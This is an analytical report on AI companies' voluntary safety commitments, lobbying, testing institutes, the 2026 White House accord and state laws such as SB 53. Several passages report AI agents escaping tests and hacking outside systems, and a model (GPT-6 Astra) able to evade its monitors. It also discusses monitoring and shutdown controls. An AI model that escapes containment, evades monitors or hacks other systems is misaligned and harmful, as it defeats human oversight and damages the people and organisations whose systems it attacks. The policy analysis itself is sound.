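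Lehane also endorsed four California bills, on independent assessment, AI auditors, young people's use of chatbots, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He admitted that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. But all four had already passed the legislature, and Newsom had signed two the day before, by Stanciuc's account. OpenAI had signalled its support for the bill on young people slightly sooner. Endorsing the other three while legislators were still deciding would have helped the bills more and required more of OpenAI. Lehane's list of state laws that OpenAI "has supported" includes SB 53, although OpenAI had spent the weeks before its passage asking for a way around it.

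OpenAI's position on the FRONTIER Act is stronger counter-evidence. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House in July with support from both parties. It came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties depending on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). On 15 September, Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

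Accepting mandatory audits is a real concession by OpenAI, which had offered "purely voluntary" testing 18 months earlier. But OpenAI did not have to give up its older aim of replacing a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, because the bill's sponsors share it. Sam Altman had already called for federal regulation in Senate testimony in May 2023. Since then, OpenAI has changed how much it wants the rules to contain.

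By July 2026 OpenAI had started calling its approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws and Congress eventually turns them into a national one (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). In 2025, OpenAI had described the states' bills mainly as helping China. OpenAI may have changed its view of the danger, or it may have learned that Congress would not override the states.

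### Election money

Some people and companies that profit from AI have also paid to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that opposes separate state rules for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026, Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

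Supporters of lighter regulation began with about five times as much money as their opponents, but these opening sums are not the totals each side had spent by the November elections. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation does not establish OpenAI's position. It is compatible with OpenAI's public statements, since Leading the Future also wants a single national framework, but the two organisations could still disagree about how strict that framework should be.

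### The September calls to slow down

Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of four rival AI companies endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published a long essay that morning warning that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, responded that Amodei was right. Altman agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay's direction was correct.

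In July, frontier companies' own employees had asked for something similar. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 who had signed a statement calling for the ability to pace development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. In akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous.

The political pressure was also unusual. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were urging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The preemption model predicts that companies will offer more restraint when stricter law becomes more likely, as it had here.

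Their offers were mostly conditional. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes a series of international agreements that Amodei ranked by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next came joint testing before release, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally a broad slowdown or pause. Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led China's, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, though slower than it could be.

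If a company achieves little by stopping alone, as in Gan's model, it is right to ask for a joint limit. But a company can also safely call for a joint limit that it expects never to happen, and get credit for being willing. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their calls were an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its own regulation.

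Anthropic took one step alone by promising outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman promised that OpenAI would follow, and said it did not need a law or an exemption from competition rules before it acted on safety. The access promises were useful, but they did not limit how fast anyone developed AI. The closest step to the restraint that Sacks demanded came 16 days later, when OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, though it did so because of the model's behaviour rather than as part of a general slowdown.

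ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported within days that the industry was split over the calls. Before the end of the month, six companies signed the White House accord on the same day that opponents blocked a Senate bill.

### The proposed standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the talks began before the September calls. They grew out of a July essay in which Hassabis proposed an American-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers. Musk instead suggested that the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models.

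The comparison with FINRA matters because FINRA has government backing. American brokers generally have to join it, a federal agency supervises it, and it can fine members or bar them from the business. The nuclear industry's INPO has similar backing, but a body that relied only on the companies' consent would look more like the early Responsible Care programme. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. Somebody must also be able to make a company fix the problems testers find.

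Amodei wanted the government to exempt companies from competition law so that they could coordinate. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies from one country should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has an obvious interest, since Cohere would have to follow standards that larger competitors wrote. But the worry is sound, because an agreement to delay dangerous models and an agreement to keep newcomers out could contain many of the same clauses. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution had the more immediate concern that companies control the arrangement and can change it until they publish firm terms for the evaluators they have promised to admit.

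### What investors and employees heard

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, so they also had prospective investors to reassure. In an interview released on the day of the slowdown calls, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If safety was the reason, OpenAI accepted a financial cost for it by postponing a large share sale. But outsiders can't rule out other reasons, such as the lawsuits and official scrutiny that followed the July attack.

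Delaying a public share offering also delays the prospectus, in which a company has to describe its main risks. Investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them, so publishing one would make it harder for OpenAI to tell legislators that a pause might be necessary without telling investors what a pause would cost.

Safety promises have helped raise money and recruit staff from the beginning. In the blogger jeanne-s's summary, Altman's early pitch to investors and employees was that people worried about safety should be the ones to build very advanced AI, and that they would support regulation. If that is accurate, OpenAI's commitments helped justify development years before it had a safety framework.

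Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. This goes further than Altman's public position in September that progress should be somewhat slower. But Amodei's public warnings were at least as dark as the employees' doubts, so the report does not show that executives were hiding what they knew. Those warnings contrast more sharply with the decision to keep building. The July letter is better evidence of how many employees are worried, because it lists its signatories, but its text is much milder than the doubts Axios reported.

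### Why a company might want a rule

Stanciuc remarks that a company asking for regulation is usually asking for a particular kind. In one post, Lehane wrote that OpenAI wanted Congress to require monitoring for misalignment and an alignment test before deployment, and that OpenAI had introduced universal monitoring for Astra and an alignment test before wider use inside the company. Such a law would have cost OpenAI relatively little and might have cost its rivals a good deal. It might also have made those rivals safer and removed their advantage over a company that had already paid for the safeguards. A company could therefore make this request out of either sincere concern for safety or commercial calculation.

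OpenAI repeatedly asked California and Congress to exempt small developers, and Anthropic's proposal covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The letters therefore give less support to the common suspicion that large companies want rules to crush start-ups. If such rules hurt anyone unfairly, it will more likely be another large developer, or one about to become large.

Lehane openly described a different benefit. He wrote that technical leadership would matter little if people did not trust AI enough to adopt it, and that safeguards were "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". He was stating legitimation as a policy goal, and his argument applies to binding rules as much as voluntary ones. This goal need not be cynical. Regulators made air travel safe, which rightly reassured people and was part of why they adopted it.

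A company's support for a rule is more telling when the company does not already meet the rule and the outcome is still open. Anthropic's August 2024 letter partly qualifies, because the bill still contained audits and state powers that worried the company, but its support was hesitant. OpenAI's backing for compulsory audits also qualifies. Altman had gone further in his 2023 Senate testimony, proposing a federal agency that could grant and withdraw licences for the most capable AI. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year, even though the bill required no licence.

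### What the public record misses

Most of this evidence comes from documents that companies expected outsiders to read. OpenAI marked its 2025 White House submission as approved for public release. In its letter on SB 1047, the company thanks Wiener's staff for several months of discussions but doesn't say what either side asked for. American lobbying disclosures list the subjects and the sums spent but not the arguments made. When a trade association cites the pledges of "many of our members", outsiders can't tell which members wanted it to. A company can also support a bill under its own name while its association opposes it.

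For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems governments consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned the control of information. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation with the wrong priorities. Interviews can reveal channels of influence that never appear in a filing, and voluntary commitments could plausibly work through several of them, but the impressions of 17 people cannot show how often lobbying changed a law.

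One could test that by comparing what companies requested with what legislators then changed. SB 1047 is a good candidate because Anthropic published a detailed list of the changes it wanted. Legislators removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and greatly narrowed the state's power to act before any harm, both of which Anthropic had requested. They did not adopt its requests to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days or to narrow whistleblower protections. Anthropic judged the amended bill to be halfway between the original and its own version. This close match does not prove that Anthropic's letter caused the changes, since other critics may have wanted them too.

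## Government testing institutes, summits and signed pledges

Government scientists in Britain and the United States do some testing of companies' models, and a company that wants to avoid a stricter law can point to that testing. But the scientists depend on the companies for access, and a bad result does not by itself stop a release.

### What the testing institutes can do

Britain launched its institute and the United States announced one in the week of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The British government said from the start that its institute was not a regulator. The American one belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which mostly develops measurements and technical standards. Neither institute began with the power to demand access to an unreleased model or block its release, so both relied on agreements with developers. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI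 agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The June 2026 White House order on access before release also asked for voluntary cooperation.

Companies were slow to cooperate at first. At Bletchley the leading developers agreed that governments should help test models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had still not given the British institute access before release, and an executive at Meta objected to repeating the process in every country. Even cooperative companies may leave testers little time. A year later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its own staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, down from months.

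When Anthropic launched an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it announced that both institutes had jointly tested the model beforehand, but the institutes did not publish their findings until four weeks later. Most of the publicly known jailbreaks they tried had got round the model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's statement was accurate, and other companies' models had similar weaknesses. But customers who see a government's name in a launch announcement may well assume that it has certified the model as safe, although the British institute had already warned that its evaluations do not do this.

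Some tests have made products safer. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI, the renamed American institute, had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could have taken over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic restructured some of its safeguards after government testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of question.

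These were real improvements, though the companies chose which cases to publicise, and quickly fixed flaws make good publicity. Clear public cases in which an institute's finding delayed a release are much harder to find. Fixing a flaw gives a company a better product to sell. If an institute concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, the company would lose revenue by withholding it, and the institute could do little more than try to persuade the company to do so.

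GPT-6 Astra is a more worrying case. OpenAI was relying partly on monitors to restrain the model, but the British institute found abilities that could help it evade them. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, less than a month after its first warning, which left any outside team little time for testing. If the institute reported its finding before the release, OpenAI went ahead despite a government's evidence that one of its main safeguards might fail. If the finding came later, it could not have informed the decision. System cards would be more useful if they always recorded when an institute received a model, when it reported back and whether it had tested the final version.

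In the United States, outsiders also have trouble learning what the government asks for. In early August 2026, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish its rulebook, which annoyed smaller developers. Keeping a test of bioweapons knowledge secret makes sense because the questions could help an attacker. The case for also keeping the conditions for passing secret seems weaker. Without them, outsiders cannot judge how much a pass means, and small companies cannot prepare for the test.

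### How the summits changed the subject

| Summit | Official name | Main request to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Let governments test models before release, and publish safety policies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Publish a framework with thresholds for stopping |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Meet the Seoul deadline; invest and build AI that serves the public |
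| Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Share data on how people use AI, and test models in more languages |

The first two summits were mainly about catastrophic risk. By the Paris summit, the emphasis had moved to investment and public benefit. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain objected partly because it thought the text did not address national security seriously enough.

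India organised its summit around people, the planet and progress. Its requests to companies were modest but sensible, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi, and governments know little about how AI is changing work. The requests did not address when a company should stop.

The hosts had good reasons to widen the agenda, because most countries will never build a frontier model and have more immediate worries about AI. But the change weakened the Seoul commitments. They don't provide for an inspector, so the next meeting was the obvious occasion to ask companies about their promises, and each new host could choose to discuss something else. The signatories that never published a framework faced few consequences.

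Governments returned to the subject of AI safety only after AI agents began breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026. That September, a group of governments called for mandatory testing, but the American government chose a voluntary agreement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump met the leaders of the largest American AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on Truth Social, his social network. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" in the accord means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks note. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order Trump signed the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

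Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The date, the six companies and the four main points all match, so both names refer to the same agreement.

The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed at Seoul, are not among them. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the text, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of checks:

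1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

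The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

Parts of the plan address what had gone wrong. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July, and the plan's first layer covers training as well as release. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the people running the controls would make such warnings harder to ignore. If all six companies carried out the plan properly, it would probably make their research safer.

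But like the codes of Responsible Care, the layers specify what a company should have in place rather than what it must achieve. None sets a capability threshold or a point at which a company must stop. The Seoul commitments, which included a promise to stop, were much stricter on paper. The auditors report their findings to the board, and the four layers give no role to CAISI or any other public body.

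Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He also said the models are so complex that it is very hard for somebody to come in and get into them, although the accord relies on outside evaluators. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which might be the most useful agency if a signatory broke its word, because it can take action against companies that deceive customers about their own practices.

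The accord became more precise in December. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that the White House's AI task force and the companies had agreed on deadlines. The companies are to set up internal safety teams and find outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and to have the internal controls and the board committees in place by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make the promises easier to check, but it is still unknown whether a company that misses one will face any consequences.

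### Who counts as an independent auditor

Everything outsiders can learn from the accord depends on the third layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to leave the worst risks out of its report. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but the criticism is right.

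METR reviewed Anthropic twice in the autumn, with far more access the second time, but either review would apparently count as an outside assessment under the accord. METR reached a sceptical conclusion even with the more limited access of the first review, but a less stubborn evaluator might not have.

Desai wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of commercial ties, and checks on the auditors' work. An assessment should also state what it did not cover, so that customers do not mistake a narrow finding for general approval. She would combine technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, with professional auditors, who know how to examine a company's controls. This would be expensive, and she concedes that small developers must be able to afford it.

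The December timetable makes these gaps more pressing because a company could meet its first deadline by signing a contract with a friendly evaluator, a month before the controls to be evaluated are due.

### Did the accord block a law?

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. The bill would require safety testing before new models are released. A single objection blocks a unanimous consent request, and Republican Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Warner expected Congress to be away until after the November elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

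The timing is the weakest part of the case that self-regulation preempted a stricter law here, even though the bill failed within hours of the industry's promise. Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, reported on 24 September that Warner planned to request unanimous consent that day, so neither side arranged the bill around the accord. Such requests also usually fail on contested bills, and senators often make them to force an opponent to object in public.

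Cruz had other reasons to object. He chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and was negotiating a separate AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would have created a duty of care for AI companies, overridden state AI laws and let the government block releases. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were already in trouble by 11 September because the senators disagreed about how far to go. Early on the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said the standstill frustrated him.

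So the chance of a federal law before the election was already close to zero, and a pledge could not have lowered it much. Causation may have run mostly the other way, with the White House turning to a voluntary agreement because Congress was stuck and Trump did not want a law. There would be a stronger case that the accord blocked a law if Cruz had cited it when he objected, or if a senator who supported one of the bills had changed sides after the signing, but no evidence of either has emerged.

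The case that the administration offered the accord *in place of* a law is much stronger. The accord gave leaders who did not want a law something to announce during an alarming month. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared beside Trump and the executives after the meeting. He promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Johnson also said that advances in AI had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was elusive.

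The accord leaves open the possibility that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, thought Sacks was treating the job as done, and summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

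Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the most open about what the companies had to gain. "Safety is how trust is earned," he said at the White House. Anthropic particularly needed trust that week because, in its leaked share prospectus, it set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology might pose existential risks to humanity.

Outside commentators were divided. Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but noted that it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal's point about the race is the strongest, because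 the agreement does nothing to make it safer for a company to slow down.

*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, by Wheeler at the Brookings Institution, is concerned with making AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. It came out about a week before the accord, so it criticizes the general approach rather than the accord's text. But the four layers do little to address that criticism, because a board committee can be independent of the executives and still owe its duties to the company.

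The accord had not ended the demand for a law by early December, if that was its purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI had both just published new statements on how to regulate AI, and Democrats were about to take control of Congress. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates sent Congress an open letter asking for immediate legislation and a separate AI regulator. The elections and continuing incidents probably did more to sustain interest in regulation than the accord did to reduce it. A better test of whether the accord can preempt legislation will come when the new Congress considers a bill and the bill's opponents decide whether to cite the accord.

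### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Companies signed two more pledges before the end of the year. The Paris Call of November 2026 is in one respect more demanding than the White House accord, because developers promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training. This is a specific ability that an outsider could check by watching a drill, although a drill with a cooperative model would not show that the mechanism works on one that resists. The promise also doesn't cover when a company must shut a model down. That question is harder, and the Seoul text at least included an attempt to answer it.

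The Dumfries House Principles are much vaguer. King Charles III invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland in the autumn, and the companies accepted ten principles in early December after two months of negotiation. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and America, drafted the principles. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to LaCasse. They promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control, and they endorse prudence, fairness, human dignity and protection of the environment.

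| | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Six American companies | Governments and companies | Companies, including four of the accord's six |
| Most specific promise | Four layers of checks, with dates | Ways to shut down a model, even during training | Models that are safe, honest and transparent by design |
| What an outsider could check | Whether the teams, evaluators and committees exist | Whether a shutdown works in a drill | Very little |
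| If a company breaks it | No known penalty | Mainly embarrassment | Unclear whether the principles bind anyone |

No developer is likely to admit that its model is dishonest by design, so a company could sign the Dumfries House Principles without changing anything. The principles may still have some use. The king said the talks had included robust debate, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argued there against building fully autonomous AI that humans might lose control of. Critics can quote him if Google builds such a system. But a photograph with the king is valuable to a company with a trust problem, and these companies gave up very little to get one.

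Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia signed both the accord and the Dumfries House Principles within about ten weeks. Each signing brought new coverage, though the later promise added almost nothing to the earlier one. A government that wanted more could ask companies to do something they don't already do, by a set date, with a named outsider to check it. The accord meets at least the second of these conditions, since its first deadline is 31 December.

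## Laws and lawsuits that build on voluntary commitments

No government has announced a penalty for breaking the White House accord. But California's attorney general can sue most of the companies that signed it for breaking their own safety frameworks, because SB 53 made following those frameworks a legal duty in January 2026. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose models that covers many of the same subjects. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for regulation in all three places, a role much like the one Christiano hoped for in 2023. They are right that many of the provisions came from the frameworks, but it is harder to tell whether the frameworks made these laws possible or made them milder.

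### What lawmakers took from the frameworks

California's legislators wrote in the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Large developers are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must describe their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessment, and the risks of models used only inside the company.

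Legislators chose which subjects companies must address but let the companies decide how to address them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the final committee hearing, calls this a "very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards. A developer could set a very high threshold for bioweapons, require modest safeguards above it, and still comply.

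Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's financial regulator will house a new oversight office. The law takes effect in January 2027.

The EU's AI Act directly obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they do. Companies that sign the Code adopt a framework with risk tiers, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and promise to proceed with development or release only if they judge the risks acceptable. They still define what is acceptable, but they must all consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.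 By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess harmful manipulation, which is very similar to the persuasion risk it had just dropped from its Preparedness Framework. Meta refused to sign but remains subject to the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from company frameworks | Published thresholds, safeguards and security measures | Much the same | Risk tiers, safeguards and conditions for going ahead |
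| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company | The company, for dangers that include four the Code lists |
| Must a company follow its own document? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | No publicly known fine | Not yet in force | No publicly known fine |

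### Did the frameworks lead to the laws?

The order of events suggests that lawmakers did not need the frameworks to start legislating. European negotiators agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, when Anthropic's RSP was three months old. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, before most of the frameworks existed. That bill would have required outside audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025.

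Legislators in both states had voted for stricter rules than those that became law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed SB 53, and Hochul negotiated the ban out of the RAISE Act. The maximum fines also fell. In New York, they had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a cut from $10 million to $1 million among the changes that legislators made to satisfy SB 53's opponents, who also got them to drop independent audits that would have started in 2030.

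New York, like California, therefore fits the pattern the environmental experiments would predict. But both governors worried about harming a valuable industry, and they might have rejected the stricter bills even if no company had written a framework. In that case, a template that companies already accepted may be the reason the states have any law at all. The frameworks probably had much more effect on what the laws contain than on whether they exist.

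Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and might give the public "a false sense of security". His objection applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed, because that law also covers only very large models and requires less of the companies that build them.

### A step beyond promises, or self-regulation in legal form

Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, is sceptical of SB 53. He thinks it requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Companies can also change their plans, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Even if the commitment had been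 in a document covered by the law, Anthropic would only have had to publish the change and its reasons, which it did anyway.

Supporters can point to legal duties in SB 53 that no pledge imposed. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories never published a framework, but the law now requires companies above a certain size to publish one. It also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. Amodei had complained in 2024 that nothing stopped companies from misleading people in this way. Companies must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

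Whistleblower protection may matter most, since outsiders can rarely see whether a company is following its framework. Employees who work on these risks can report a breach to the attorney general. If they show that the report contributed to the company punishing them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. But legislators removed contractors from this protection, and it does not cover most other staff.

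SB 53 therefore mainly discourages decoupling, in which a company writes one thing and does another. It does not require the company to write anything demanding. This still improves on the Seoul commitments, under which a company could write a weak framework and fail to follow it without any penalty. A side effect is that a company with a strict framework has more ways to break the law than a company with a vague one.

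The rules on reporting incidents have a larger gap. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company without physically hurting anyone does not meet that definition. It might fall under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators narrowed some categories from earlier drafts to cover only incidents that result in harm, which makes the reports less useful as warnings.

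The European Union can impose much larger fines. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times the most that California could collect for one violation. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

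Laws can weaken over time too. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI law on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending with a much narrower version. A judge had already barred the state from enforcing the original while the court considered a challenge by xAI, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI models, cybersecurity and reactions from the Trump administration*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Still, xAI had to sue to avoid Colorado's law, whereas a company can rewrite its own voluntary policy whenever it likes.

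### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The watchdog argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with this rating needed safeguards against misalignment, such as deception or sabotage, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

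OpenAI denied any breach. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only for a model that combines dangerous hacking skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It called the original wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI concluded from its tests and the judgment of internal experts that the model lacked such autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy of this kind. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

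OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it when its application came into question, and ran the tests that showed it did not apply. If courts accept such explanations, the duty to follow one's own framework will restrain only companies whose frameworks are clearly worded. A court might instead read unclear wording against the company that chose it, which would encourage clearer drafting. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have settled the question since.

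### Why Anthropic keeps two frameworks

Anthropic does not rely on its RSP to comply with these laws. It has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Williams and Freund describe as how it meets its statutory obligations. When Anthropic published the framework in December 2025, it said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

There are ordinary reasons for this. The two documents cover different risks. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and cyberattacks by AI, while version 3 of the RSP removed its references to all three. The RSP also changes often. If every ambitious sentence in it could lead to a fine, Anthropic's lawyers would probably have most of them removed.

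But the separation matters legally, because SB 53 lets the state seek a penalty when a company "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If the Compliance Framework is the only document that counts, the state could not fine Anthropic for breaking a promise made only in the RSP, for example by publishing a Risk Report late or by releasing a model that it had promised to hold back while it had a clear lead. The promises that go furthest beyond the law, which do the most to reassure worried employees, would then have the least legal force.

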